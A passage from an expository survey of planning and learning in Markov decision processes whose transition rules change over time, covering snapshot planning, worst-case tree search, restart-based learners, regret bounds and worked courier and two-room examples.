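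This caution is harder to defend near the end of a game, when little time remains to use an option. In Shin and Ariely's first experiment, players still switched 1.3 times in the last ten clicks when options could disappear, compared with 0.75 times when they could not. In Ejova and colleagues' experiment with nine equal doors, players still switched about four times in the last ten clicks. A dislike of losing options would explain this, but so would a habit that serves people well in longer tasks and that they fail to drop near the end.

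## Planning when the transition rules change

When a door vanishes because a player neglects it, a move that used to work stops working, which is a simple case of a changing transition rule. In a general Markov decision process, any move can become easier, harder or impossible over time, so the agent's state at the time of the change matters. Even an agent that knows the current rules exactly must decide whether to plan as if they will last.

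### Backward induction and snapshot planning

If the agent knows in advance how the rules will change, it can compute an optimal policy by starting at the last step and working backward. Let Vₜ(s) be the highest expected total reward from step t to the end, starting in state s. Nothing remains after the last step T, so V is zero at T + 1. For every earlier step,

Vₜ(s) = maxₐ [ rₜ(s, a) + Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ],

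where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Musavi and Ornik (2026), in *Dynamic Regret in Time-varying MDPs with Intermittent Information*, use this recursion to define the best that a fully informed agent could do. The amount of work grows only in proportion to the number of steps. With 100 states, four actions and 1,000 steps, the agent has to evaluate 400,000 combinations of step, state and action.

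This method produces a separate decision rule for each step. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) traces it to work by Hinderer in the 1970s.

Suppose a courier has six days of work on either bank of a river. The north bank pays 5 a day for the first three days and 1 a day after that, while the south bank always pays 4. Crossing the bridge takes a whole day, which pays nothing, and the bridge closes for good after day 3. Working backward from day 6 gives these values:

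| Day | Value of being on the north bank | Best choice there | Value of being on the south bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | stay | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | stay | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | stay | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | cross | 16 |
| 2 | 17 | stay | 20 |
| 1 | 22 | stay | 24 |

A courier who starts in the north should work there for two days, cross on the third and earn 22 in total.

A snapshot planner instead makes a new plan every day as if that day's pay and bridge would last. It stays in the north for three days, because 5 is more than 4, and is then stuck there at 1 a day, earning 18 in total. If the bridge stayed open, the same planner would cross on day 4 and earn 23, and backward induction could do no better. The fall in pay hurts the snapshot planner only because it is combined with the closure.

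The courier who crosses on day 3 gives up 5 in pay that day to earn more later. This is not strictly hedging, because nothing is uncertain, just as with the robot that walks to spare its motors.

Agents seldom know the whole path of change, but a forecast of the next few steps can be nearly as good. *When Should a Robot Replan?* (Musavi, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Zhang and co-authors that regret falls exponentially with the length of the forecast if the process mixes, meaning that an agent's starting position soon stops mattering. Specifically, if two agents start in any two states, one following the planner's policy and the other the optimal policy, their probabilities of being in each state must overlap by at least a fixed amount η after m steps. The loss per step from looking only H steps ahead is then multiplied by 1 − η for every m steps of forecast. With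 η = ½ and m = 5, a forecast of 51 steps reduces this loss about a thousandfold.

The river example does not mix after the bridge closes, because couriers on opposite banks can never meet again. On day 3, a courier with a two-day forecast would still stay in the north, since staying gives a total of 6 and crossing gives 4. With a three-day forecast, the courier would cross, since crossing gives 8 and staying gives 7.

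### Two rooms and a coin

The courier knew in advance what would change. Now suppose that two rooms each give a reward of 0.8 per step for five steps. For the next five steps, one room gives 1 per step and the other gives 0, with a fair coin flip determining which. The planner knows all of this except how the coin will land.

If the doors stay open and moving is free, the planner can enter either room, earn 4, see how the coin lands, change rooms if necessary and earn another 5. This strategy, called tracking, earns 9 in total, which is the most anyone could earn even if they knew the result of the toss in advance.

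Suppose instead that each door locks behind anyone who enters. Committing to a room at the start earns 4 and then either 5 or nothing, for an average of 6.5. The planner can also wait outside, where it earns c a step, and enter the better room after the toss. Waiting earns 5c + 5 in total, which is better than committing when c exceeds 0.3. At c = 0.5, waiting earns 7.5. Compared with committing, it gives up 1.5 during the first five steps and gains 2.5 on average afterward.

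A snapshot planner never waits if c is below 0.8. Under the current rules both rooms yield 0.8 forever, so it calculates no benefit from leaving and no loss from the lock. When c is between 0.3 and 0.8, this mistake lowers its expected total by 5c − 1.5.

Waiting outside only preserves the planner's options. It provides no information, because the planner will see how the coin lands from any location. Waiting is useful only if the doors lock and the result is uncertain. If the doors locked but the planner already knew the result, it would enter the right room at once and earn 9.

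The value of waiting also depends on how likely the change is. If the toss happens with probability p, and both rooms otherwise keep giving a reward of 0.8, waiting is better when c exceeds 0.8 − p/2. With a 20 percent chance of a toss, the planner should wait only if it earns more than 0.7 a step outside.

A lock is an extreme switching cost. If the planner can leave a room for a fee k of up to 5, it earns 9 − k/2 on average by entering at once, since it pays the fee half the time. At c = 0.5, waiting is better only if the fee is above 3. A fee of 5 or more has the same effect as a lock, because the planner gains nothing by paying it.

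*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves a similar-sounding result for fixed processes. Under certain symmetry conditions, keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose an agent can turn left toward one final state or right toward three others, and will stay forever in the one it chooses. If each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward, turning right is optimal in three cases out of four. "Tends" refers to the share of reward functions for which an action is optimal, as the later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also explains. The agent may know its reward function and go straight to the best state, and neither that function nor the transition rules change. The theorem averages over goals an agent could have. Whether an agent with one known goal should wait outside the two rooms depends instead on c and on the probability of the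 toss.

### How much foresight can be worth

The examples suggest that looking ahead matters most when moves are hard to undo. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020) prove a general limit on how much looking ahead can help when every move can be undone, in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*.

Let ρₜ be the highest long-run average reward that an agent could earn if the rewards and transition rules of step t lasted forever. The sum of ρₜ over all steps is the benchmark of snapshot optima. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. B_r is the variation budget for mean rewards, defined as for bandits. B_p is the corresponding budget for transition probabilities, where the size of each change is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. If a move that always worked now always fails, that change uses 2 units of B_p.

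Proposition 1 of the paper assumes that every snapshot has a diameter of at most D, so that an agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. It also assumes that the horizon T is at least B_r + 2D·B_p. Then every policy satisfies

expected total reward ≤ Σ ρₜ + 4(D + 1)√((B_r + 2D·B_p) T).

This includes the policy that backward induction produces, which has the whole future built into it.

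The proof compares the agent with one snapshot at a time:

1. Divide the horizon into windows of W steps and take the snapshot at the start of each window.
2. If the rules stayed fixed during the window, an agent could beat W times that snapshot's average only by starting in a favorable state. The proof values this head start at no more than 2D, because the agent can reach any state in about D steps and each step yields at most 1.
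3. Changes during the window add at most 2W times the variation in it. A change in transitions counts 2D times as much as an equal change in rewards, since it can put the agent in a state that is worth up to 2D more.
4. Over all windows, this adds up to at most 4DT/W + 2W(B_r + 2D·B_p). Setting W to about √(T/(B_r + 2D·B_p)) gives the bound.

For a million steps with B_r = 10 and B_p = 1, foresight can add at most about 45,000 to the benchmark if D = 2, and at most 241,000 if D = 10. At D = 100 the formula gives 5.9 million, which is not a useful bound because no policy could earn that much in a million steps.

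An agent that anticipates a change in the transition rules can be in the right place when it happens, but this saves only the time it would take to get there afterward. When change is slow and the agent can move between states quickly, it therefore cannot do much better than the snapshot benchmark by anticipating changes. The same limit applies to hedging, because an agent that hedges knows less about the future than one with perfect foresight.

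However, the proposition does not show that an agent can reach the benchmark, let alone that replanning on every snapshot will do so. Suppose room A always pays 0.8, while room B alternates between 0.800005 and 0.799995. Moving between them takes one step, which pays nothing. Over a million steps, the fluctuations add up to a B_r of 10, and the bound on what foresight can add is about 25,000. A planner that always maximizes the long-run average of the current snapshot leaves A when B is ahead, but by the time it arrives A is ahead, so it turns back. It spends the whole horizon moving between rooms and earns almost nothing, although staying in either room would earn 800,000.

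A planner could avoid this by keeping each plan for a while. Musavi and Ornik cite a 2024 finding by Lee and co-authors that pausing between policy updates can improve performance in changing environments. Cheung and colleagues' learning algorithm also keeps one policy for a whole episode. Its regret against the snapshot benchmark is of order T^(3/4) for fixed budgets, so an agent can come close to the benchmark over a long enough horizon if every snapshot has a bounded diameter.

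When moves cannot be undone, D is infinite and the proposition sets no limit. The snapshot optimum then depends on the starting room, because the best possible average reward is 0 when locked in the bad room and 1 in the good room.

The difference is large in a longer version of the two-room example, with 500,000 steps before the coin toss and 500,000 after it. The rewards change only once, by at most 0.8. If the doors stay open and a move takes one step, foresight can add at most about 7,200 to the benchmark. If the doors lock, a planner who knows the result of the toss in advance earns 900,000, while one who commits without knowing it earns 650,000 on average. A small variation budget therefore does not make snapshot planning safe if the agent can get trapped.

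### Planning for the worst drift

An agent that knows today's rules but has no forecast may still know a speed limit for how they change. Lecarpentier and Rachelson call their worst-case planner for this situation Risk-Averse Tree Search, or RATS. It treats the environment as an opponent and works as follows:

1. From the current state, the planner builds a tree of all possible actions, the states that each could lead to, the actions available there, and so on to a fixed depth.
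2. It assigns a value to each state at the bottom of the tree. If the task is not over by then, it can use the value of some policy under today's rules, minus an allowance for drift.
3. Working upward, it values each action under the worst permitted rules. For an action k steps ahead, it subtracts k times the speed limit from today's reward. It also shifts as much probability toward the least valuable next state as k steps of drift allow.
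4. In each state, it assumes that it will pick the action with the highest worst-case value. It takes the best action at the top of the tree, receives a new snapshot and builds a new tree.

The limit applies to the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that moves multiplied by the distance it moves. Suppose a step along a path succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a ditch one unit away. If the limit is 0.1 per step, RATS plans as if the same step will succeed with probability only 0.6 three steps from now.

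RATS can be more pessimistic than the speed limit justifies. To keep the search manageable, it limits how far each future rule can be from today's rule, but not from the rule one step earlier. The imagined opponent may therefore shift probability in one direction at the first step and in the opposite direction at the second, changing the rule by up to three times the limit in a single step.

The search also takes a lot of computation, since the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. With 20 states and four actions, a tree of depth six could have up to 80⁶, or about 260 billion, end points. A shallower tree relies more on the values at the bottom, but discounting reduces the effect of errors there. With a discount factor of 0.9 and depth six, an error of 1 at the bottom changes the value at the top by at most 0.53.

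### The bridge experiment

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid. An agent starts between two goals, each worth 1. A bridge leads to each goal, past holes that end the run with a reward of −1. The right-hand goal is closer, so its reward is discounted less, with a discount factor of 0.9. At first every move works as intended. Later, moves to the left or right can slip sideways, with a probability that rises to as much as 0.45 in each direction. The experimenters varied which bridge became slippery.

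They compared RATS with a snapshot planner and with a planner that knew the whole future. The snapshot planner always set off to the right, toward the closer goal, because nothing in the first snapshot showed any danger. RATS always set off to the left. The table gives the average return, with the average of the worst 5 percent of runs in parentheses:

| Bridge that becomes slippery | RATS | Snapshot planner | Planner that knows the future |
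|---|---|---|---|
| Left only | −0.03 (−0.81) | 0.48 (−0.90) | 0.47 (−0.90) |
| Both equally | −0.03 (−0.81) | −0.46 (−0.90) | −0.08 (−0.81) |
| Right only | 0.67 (0.10) | −0.78 (−0.90) | 0.66 (−0.03) |

The cautious choice lost about 0.5 when only the left bridge became slippery and gained about 1.45 when only the right one did. If exactly one bridge is going to become slippery, RATS therefore has the higher expected return when the chance that it is the right one is above roughly 26 percent. RATS goes left whatever that chance is, while a planner with a well-founded estimate of it could choose accordingly.

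RATS protected against bad outcomes less than the figures for the worst runs suggest. A return of −0.90 is the penalty for a hole discounted by one step, and −0.81 is the same penalty discounted by two, so in the first two rows the worst runs of RATS also ended in a hole, only one step later. Caution made a real difference to the worst runs only when the right bridge alone became slippery. Each planner also had only 96 episodes, so the worst 5 percent consists of at most about five runs. The planner that knew the future should have had the highest average in every row, so its slightly lower scores must be due to chance.

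RATS hedges differently from someone who waits outside the two rooms. It commits to one bridge immediately and keeps no alternative available.

### Less caution with more data

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Act as You Learn*, argue that such caution is excessive. They also object that an agent rarely knows the new rules right after a change. In their version of the problem, the agent learns only that the rules have changed and must act to find out how. As it gathers data about a part of the environment, it has less reason to assume the worst there.

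ADA-MCTS builds on Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates thousands of possible continuations, most of them from promising actions. A neural network predicts the result of each move and estimates two kinds of uncertainty, one from a lack of data and one from the randomness of the environment. The agent simulates a move with this new model only if neither estimate exceeds that of its model from before the change by more than a set threshold. Otherwise it assumes the worst result possible under the old model. The agent can therefore take more risks in some parts of a grid than in others.

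The experiments used three grid problems in which moves could slip. Before the change, a move went as intended with probability 0.7, and afterward with a probability between 0.4 and 1. One problem was a modified bridge with an extra hole, in which no route was safe. ADA-MCTS had to learn the new rules, while some versions of plain tree search and RATS received them. These are some of the average returns:

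| Problem | Chance that a move goes as intended | Plain search, given the new rules | RATS, given the new rules | ADA-MCTS, learning the new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 0.5 | −0.70 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Frozen lake | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Frozen lake | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Bridge | 0.5 | −0.44 | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| Bridge | 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| Bridge | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

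Caution raised returns on very slippery ice and lowered them when moves were nearly certain to work. When RATS had only the rules from before the change and moves had become completely reliable, its average return on the frozen lake was zero, because it avoided the holes so cautiously that it never reached the goal. ADA-MCTS had a higher average return than the fully informed RATS in 16 of the 18 settings, although many of the differences were smaller than the margins of error.

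These results support the claim that an agent should become less cautious as it learns, but they are weak evidence about hedging against future change. The rules changed once and then stayed fixed, so a planner that had the new rules faced no further change. Under those conditions, a perfect search for the highest expected return cannot do worse on average than a cautious one. Plain search did far worse than RATS on slippery ice, even with 30,000 simulations per decision, so the gap must reflect the limits of the search. Pessimism seems to have compensated for an unreliable planner. RATS was also limited to looking three moves ahead, because deeper trees took hours for a single decision.

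### Replanning at intervals

RATS gets a new snapshot at every step, which is often unrealistic. A robot, for example, may lack the energy to keep measuring its surroundings and recomputing its plan. Musavi and Ornik study an agent that observes the world only at certain update times. At each update, it estimates the current transition rules from the data so far and a known limit on how fast the rules can drift. Like a snapshot planner, it then plans a fixed number of steps ahead as if the estimated rules would last. It uses the resulting policy until the next update.

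The regret bound separates the loss at update times from the additional loss between updates. The main part of the additional loss is proportional to both the speed of drift and the length of the interval, while mixing limits how long each error has an effect. As a simplified example, suppose the rules drift by ε per step and the loss at each step is ε times the age of the plan. With updates every n steps, the average loss per step is about nε/2, so halving it takes twice as many updates.

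Suppose the agent has a fixed number of updates and the drift is faster in some periods than in others. By the same arithmetic, the best interval between updates is proportional to 1/√ε, where ε is the drift rate, so the agent should update twice as often when the drift is four times as fast.

Musavi and colleagues developed an online rule for this choice. At each step, the agent computes a score from the remaining horizon, the drift since the last update and how much that drift could affect later rewards. It updates when the score passes a threshold, or when it has waited as long as it would if the remaining updates were evenly spaced. With 50 updates for 1,000 steps, the maximum wait starts at about 20 steps and grows when the agent updates early, because fewer updates remain. Between updates, the agent does not see its state, so it assumes that each move had the most likely result.

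The rule did better than other ways of using the same budget in simulations of a Mars rover on ground where wheel slip changed over time, and in tests with a small quadrotor flying among obstacles. It requires known limits on drift, and its designers tuned the threshold and the weights of the score in trial runs.

The rule controls only when the agent looks and replans, so it does not steer the agent toward states where a surprise would be easier to handle. The regret bound also assumes mixing, so it does not cover a rover that can drive into a crater and never get out.

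## Learning a changing decision process

An agent learning transition rules while they change can test an action only in its current state, a limitation that doesn't arise in bandits. Its policy therefore determines which parts of the process it has recent data on. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019) explain in *Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* that the agent must visit every state often enough to keep its estimates accurate, which takes longer when states are hard to reach from one another.

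*Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) describes a dominant line of work that assumes a limit on the total change or the number of switches and relies on optimism, restarts or forgetting. These methods come from bandits. In a decision process, forgetting old data can leave the agent with a badly wrong model, even if it can always reach every state in one step.

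### Two bridges, one always open

Cheung and colleagues prove this with a process that has two states and two actions in each. Suppose the courier from the last section can cross between the two banks of the river by an east bridge or a west bridge. Exactly one bridge is open at any time, and trying the closed one leaves the courier on the same bank for that step. The courier can always cross in one step by choosing the open bridge, so every snapshot has a diameter of 1.

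Suppose the courier estimates the rules from a window of 1,000 steps, during which the bridges swap three times:

| Steps | Open bridge | What the courier does |
|---|---|---|
| 1–250 | west | tries the east bridge from the north and stays there |
| 251–500 | east | crosses by the east bridge at once, then tries the west bridge from the south |
| 501–750 | west | tries the east bridge from the south and stays there |
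| 751–1,000 | east | crosses by the east bridge at once, then tries the west bridge from the north |

From each bank, the east bridge has worked once in 251 attempts and the west bridge never in 249. The courier concludes that crossing takes 251 steps on average. This estimate grows in proportion to the length of the window, so more data makes it worse. Trying a closed bridge can still be a reasonable choice, because it keeps the courier on a bank with high rewards.

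Each success rate is a correct average over the steps on which the courier tried that bridge. But nearly all the data on the east bridge, and all the data on the west bridge, come from times when that bridge was closed. Together, the two rates imply that both bridges were closed at once, which never happened. In an ordinary bandit, stale data distort an arm's estimated reward by at most the change within the window. Here they distort the estimated travel time between states by a factor of 251, and errors in transition probabilities do more harm when estimated travel times are long.

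An optimistic learner is partly protected because it assumes the most favorable rules its data allow. With a horizon of a million steps and a 5 percent risk of error, the usual margins around the courier's estimates are so wide that crossing in about two steps remains plausible. With a window of 100,000 steps, the margins are narrower, and even the most favorable estimate of the crossing time is about 18 steps.

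### An extra margin of optimism

The remedy of Cheung and colleagues builds on UCRL2, an optimistic learner for fixed processes by Jaksch and co-authors. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. For every action in every state, it estimates the mean reward and the transition probabilities from the last W steps.
2. It puts a margin around each estimate. For transition probabilities, the margin is 2√(2S ln(SAT/δ)/N) + η, where S is the number of states, A the average number of actions per state, N the number of times the agent took that action in the window, and δ the accepted risk of error. The first part shrinks with more data, while the extra margin η does not.
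3. Among all processes within these margins, it finds the one with the highest long-run average reward and computes the best policy for it.
4. It follows that policy until the current step is a multiple of W, or until it has taken some action as often under this policy as in the preceding window.

If the transition rules have changed by at most η during the window, the current rules almost certainly lie within the margins. At least one process that the agent considers plausible then has a diameter no greater than the true one, which is enough to limit the regret. If the rules have changed by more than η, the agent may be badly misled, but this can happen in only about B_p/η windows because each such change uses more than η of the transition budget B_p. Without the extra margin, even a tiny drift could leave the current rules outside the margins, and the budget would not usefully limit the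 number of bad windows.

The three swaps in the courier's window use six units of the budget, so that window is one of the exceptions. The extra margin keeps such windows rare when the budget is small, but it doesn't correct the courier's estimates.

A larger η also makes the agent take more unrealistic processes seriously, which adds regret of order DηT. With the best settings, the regret against the snapshot benchmark is at most of order

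D (B_r + B_p + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4),

up to logarithmic factors. Here D is the largest diameter of any snapshot, and B_r is the variation budget for rewards. For the two bridges with T = 10^6, B_r = 10 and B_p = 1, the recommended window is about 1,900 steps, η is about 0.06, and the regret is about 132,000, ignoring constants. With ten states, four actions and a diameter of 10, the formula exceeds the number of steps until the horizon reaches about 900 million.

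An agent that doesn't know the budgets can let a second learner choose W and η. Bandit-over-reinforcement-learning (BORL) chooses them anew for each block, like the earlier bandit-over-bandit method. But in a decision process, a block's starting state depends on earlier choices. A courier who ends one block on the poor bank begins the next at a disadvantage, whatever the new settings are. Cheung and colleagues therefore replace Exp3 with Exp3.P, a variant designed for rewards that depend on the learner's past choices.

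BORL has the same regret bound as the version that is given the budgets. For bandits, learning the window length added a term of order T^(3/4) to a bound of order T^(2/3). For Markov decision processes, the bound was already of order T^(3/4), so a term of that order does not change its rate.

The extra margin is unnecessary if, for every pair of states, some action always leads from one to the other with at least a fixed probability. A ferry that runs at every step with probability at least 0.2 would satisfy this condition, and no mixture of old data could make it look useless. Cheung and colleagues show that a mild condition on demand also makes the margin unnecessary in one inventory problem, where a shop decides how much stock to order.

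### Upper and lower bounds

In parallel work, Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019) achieved regret of order T^(2/3) in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm also restarts an optimistic learner and widens its margins, but it widens them by the exact amount of change in each phase between restarts. The current rules therefore stay within the margins with high probability. However, the agent must know in advance how much the rules will change in each phase.

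Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, list these results beside a lower bound that also grows like T^(2/3). *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) derives the same dependence on the horizon and the total change. The table applies the formulas to the two-bridge example, without constants or logarithms:

| Result | Order of the regret, with B = B_r + B_p | Two bridges, a million steps | Required knowledge of the change |
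|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues (BORL) | D (B + 1)^(1/4) S^(2/3) A^(1/2) T^(3/4) | 132,000 | none |
| Ortner and colleagues | D B^(1/3) S A^(1/2) T^(2/3) | 63,000 | amount in every phase |
| Lower bound | D^(2/3) B^(1/3) S^(1/3) A^(1/3) T^(2/3) | 35,000 | – |

Ortner and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the whole changing process instead of the snapshot benchmark, but the limit on foresight in the last section implies that this difference is too small to affect the comparison of rates. The bounds differ more in their dependence on the number of states, which alone makes the upper bound 100 times the lower bound when there are 1,000 states. The constants are also large. At 95 percent confidence, their full bound for the two bridges over a million steps is about 41 million, so it guarantees nothing.

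Wei and Luo also claimed better rates for continuing decision processes with MASTER. But Gerogiannis and colleagues showed that its tests for change are not triggered at practical horizons, and their later paper *DARLING* reports an error in the proof of MASTER's regret bound.

### The work of updating a plan

Regret bounds measure lost reward, not computing time. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) ask how much computation it takes to update a solution after a change that the agent knows about. They consider the smallest possible change, which shifts probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state.

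For a process with S states, A actions and H steps, keeping an approximation of the optimal value up to date takes nearly SAH operations per change, averaged over a long series of changes. With 1,000 states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is on the order of a million operations for one altered probability. The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that implies P ≠ NP. The conjecture is roughly that no algorithm for a standard logic problem can be much faster than trying every possible assignment.

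The proof uses a process in which the agent chooses one of many sets and then lands on a random element of it. Some elements lead to a reward, and a series of small changes alters which ones do. After each round of changes, one can tell from the optimal value whether one of the sets contains all the rewarding elements or every set contains only a small fraction of them. A much faster way to update the value would contradict the conjecture, which limits how quickly these two cases can be told apart.

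Adding a new action is much easier, and the time to update grows only polynomially in the horizon and the required precision. One reason to expect this is that a new action can only raise the values of states, while a changed probability can raise or lower them. The hardness result describes the worst case, and many real changes affect only a small part of a plan. Papadimitriou and Peng see the hardness result as a sign that restarting may be better than updating.

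### Restarts without a model

RestartQ-UCB, an algorithm by Mao and colleagues, uses restarts and never estimates the transition rules. It learns in episodes of H steps, each from a given starting state. For every state, action and step of an episode, it stores a Q-value, an estimate of the total reward from that point to the end of the episode. Each restart sets every Q-value to its theoretical maximum, and the values fall as evidence comes in. The agent therefore tries each action until it has enough evidence that another is better.

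The regret of RestartQ-UCB is within a factor of H^(1/3) of a lower bound for this setting, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations, it earned about as much reward as a leading competitor while using 0.18 percent of the computing time. Touati and Vincent gradually discount old data instead of restarting, in processes where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. Their regret bound grows as the number of episodes to the power ¾.

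For a problem with five states, five actions, five-step episodes, 50,000 steps in total and a total variation of 10, RestartQ-UCB's formula gives about 20 learning periods. The agent therefore erases everything it has learned every 500 episodes. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) argues that these restarts discard useful knowledge and often happen when nothing has changed, and it proposes three alternatives.

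A partial restart raises each Q-value only by as much as the optimal value could have changed. Suppose an estimate has fallen to 1 in a five-step episode. A full restart would reset it to 5. If the budgets are 0.2 for rewards and 0.1 for transitions, and no later Q-value can exceed 3, a partial restart raises it to 1 + 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 × 3 = 1.35. The partial restart leaves the agent much less to relearn, but the agent needs to know the budgets.

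With adaptive restarts, the agent starts learning afresh only if it expects to gain more reward than it loses while relearning. Suppose it earned 100 in the period when it first learned the task, has since earned as much as 300 in a period of the same length, and now earns 250. With n such periods left, it can expect 250n if it continues and 100 + 300(n − 1) if it restarts, so it restarts if more than four periods remain. Unlike a fixed schedule, this rule accounts for how long the agent could use what it would learn.

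A selective restart changes only the Q-values of actions that led to a place where the outcome has changed. Nonaka and colleagues combined it with a different learner, RandomizedQ.

The experiments used two kinds of small test problem, with five trials in each. In randomly generated processes, combining partial and adaptive restarts cut the regret of RestartQ-UCB by 74 percent. In a "combination lock", where the agent finds the reward only after a long series of correct actions, the same method cut regret by 45 percent when the lock changed abruptly. Selective restarts cut regret by 91 percent there, although part of this gain may come from using a different learner, and regret began to build up again after several thousand episodes.

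The adaptive rule monitors only the agent's own reward. As Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge, it misses any change that does not lower this reward, such as a better path opening elsewhere, so it does not protect against the unseen improvements in Garivier and Moulines's lower bound. The tests also suggest that worst-case theory can require too much exploration. RestartQ-UCB did best when the experimenters switched off its margin for uncertainty, so that it explored mainly because of its high starting values.

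### Robots with weakening motors

Robots move through a continuous range of positions and speeds, so they can't keep a separate estimate for every state. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (Iten, Lee et al., 2026) studies learners that fit one model to all retained data and use it to predict the result of any action. The model's estimated uncertainty usually shrinks as data accumulate. If the robot has changed in the meantime, the model can be wrong even where this estimate is low, because the estimate is calculated as if all the data came from the same system.

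The two algorithms either erase the data at regular intervals or keep a sliding window of recent episodes. Both choose the policy that maximizes predicted reward plus a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. The regret bound again reflects a tradeoff between having too little data and using stale data. The suggested interval between resets is √N for N episodes, ignoring a factor for the complexity of the system. Over 10,000 episodes, the robot would erase its data every 100 episodes.

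In simulations of a pendulum and two running or hopping robots, the researchers gradually weakened the motors. A learner that kept all its data accumulated far more regret than either new algorithm. The researchers also tested the reset version on a real radio-controlled car that had to turn around and park. At full throttle the best method was to slide into place, but from episode 14 onward they lowered the maximum throttle until sliding no longer worked. After 30 episodes, the learner with periodic resets parked the car, but the one that kept all its data could not.

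The comparison learner also had an exploration bonus, so these results support forgetting but do not show whether exploration helped. The experiments covered only gradual weakening and used a reset interval and window length tuned by hand.

### When mistakes last

If the car gets stuck against a wall, it starts again in the next episode. In a continuing process with a finite diameter D, the agent can recover from any state within D steps on average. Both assumptions limit how much reward the agent can lose from a single mistake. They exclude cases such as a bridge that closes permanently or a door that locks behind the agent.

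Without such a limit, low regret may be impossible. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms, and the door locks behind it. One room gives a reward of 1 per step forever, the other gives nothing, and the agent can't tell them apart before entering. On average, it loses at least half the reward it could have earned, however long the horizon, because it can't leave once it learns which room it chose. An optimistic learner expects high reward from both rooms, so it does no better than one that picks a door at random.

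A route with no trap stays safe in a fixed environment, but a changing environment can add one later, so every new test carries a new risk. Suppose each test of a neglected route has a 0.1 percent chance of trapping the agent permanently. An agent that tests the route every 1,000 steps makes 1,000 tests in a million steps and has a 37 percent chance of never being trapped. Testing to stay informed then conflicts with preserving the agent's options.

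*Predictive Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) weakens the usual assumption by defining a diameter for the changing process as a whole. This diameter is the longest expected time an agent needs, from any state and any starting time, to reach whichever state is then the most valuable. The definition allows one-way moves out of poor states. It also allows a bridge that closes for 20 days and then reopens, although a snapshot taken during the closure has an infinite diameter.

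The new diameter also limits how much more one state can be worth than another. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) uses a similar difference in its regret bounds for fixed processes. But if a courier can be stranded forever on the poorer bank, the difference in value between the banks grows with the number of days remaining, so it has no fixed limit.

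## What trained agents do in changing environments

Designers wrote the rules of the algorithms described so far, including when to test an arm, how fast to forget old data and when to restart. A neural network can also learn such behavior in training, without anyone specifying it. Its behavior then depends on the changes it was trained on and on how much it can remember.

### Tracking in a world that never changes

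Sutton, Koop and Silver (2007) showed in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* that a learner that keeps adjusting can outperform every learner that settles on one solution, even in a stationary environment. They use "tracking" broadly, to mean continually updating an estimate. Koop (2008) works through an example in *Investigating Experience*.

An agent wanders at random among twenty places, ten in a black region and ten in a white one. It cannot see its position, but it sometimes looks at the color of its current place, and has to predict the probability of black. It can store only one number, w, which gives the prediction y = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). After each look, it adds α(s − y) to w, where s is 1 for black and 0 for white, and α is the step size.

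If the step size shrinks over time, w settles at 0 and the agent predicts 0.5 forever. With α fixed at 4, the prediction changes with the agent's surroundings. Starting from 0.5, one black observation raises it to 0.88 and another to 0.92. If the agent then crosses into the white region, one white observation lowers it to 0.23.

Koop measured the loss as the negative natural log of the probability the agent had assigned to the color it then saw. Always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. With the best step size tested, the loss was 0.10 when the agent looked on 80 percent of steps and 0.45 when it looked on 20 percent. In the second case, the agent had often moved far by the time it looked again, and letting w decay toward zero between looks reduced the loss below 0.45.

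Tracking helps here because the agent has so little memory. An agent that could store a probability for each of the twenty places could update them by Bayes' rule and wouldn't need a step size. This agent stores only one number, so it can't represent where it is, and the color seems to change over time even though the world is fixed.

Koop also describes a test on 5 × 5 Go. Two programs rated positions by adding up learned weights for small patterns of stones. The converging program learned its weights from 250,000 games against itself and then kept them. The tracking program started each game with random weights and, before every move, retrained them on 10,000 simulated games from the current position. The tracking program won 62.5 percent of games when the patterns covered single points and 86.5 percent when they covered up to 3 × 3 points, with less than half the computing time. Retraining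 can help because a stone in the center is usually valuable on this board, but in some positions only a corner move wins. Simulating games from the current position is also a form of search, which the converging program did not use, so continual learning may not explain the whole advantage.

A Go program played better with both permanent and temporary weights than with either alone. In Silver's tests against the weakest setting of another Go program, it won 5 percent of games with only permanent weights, 18 percent with only temporary weights, and 32 percent with both.

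An agent can also learn its step size from experience. Sutton and colleagues found that this improved performance greatly in a color-prediction task but only slightly in a comparable task where converging was enough. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) later described agents that learn more slowly about parts of the environment that seem stable and more quickly about parts that start to change.

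### Adapting with frozen weights

The Go programs adapt by changing their weights, the numbers that determine how they respond to an input. A recurrent network can also adapt through its internal state, which it updates at every step and which serves as a memory. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained such networks on many bandits as follows:

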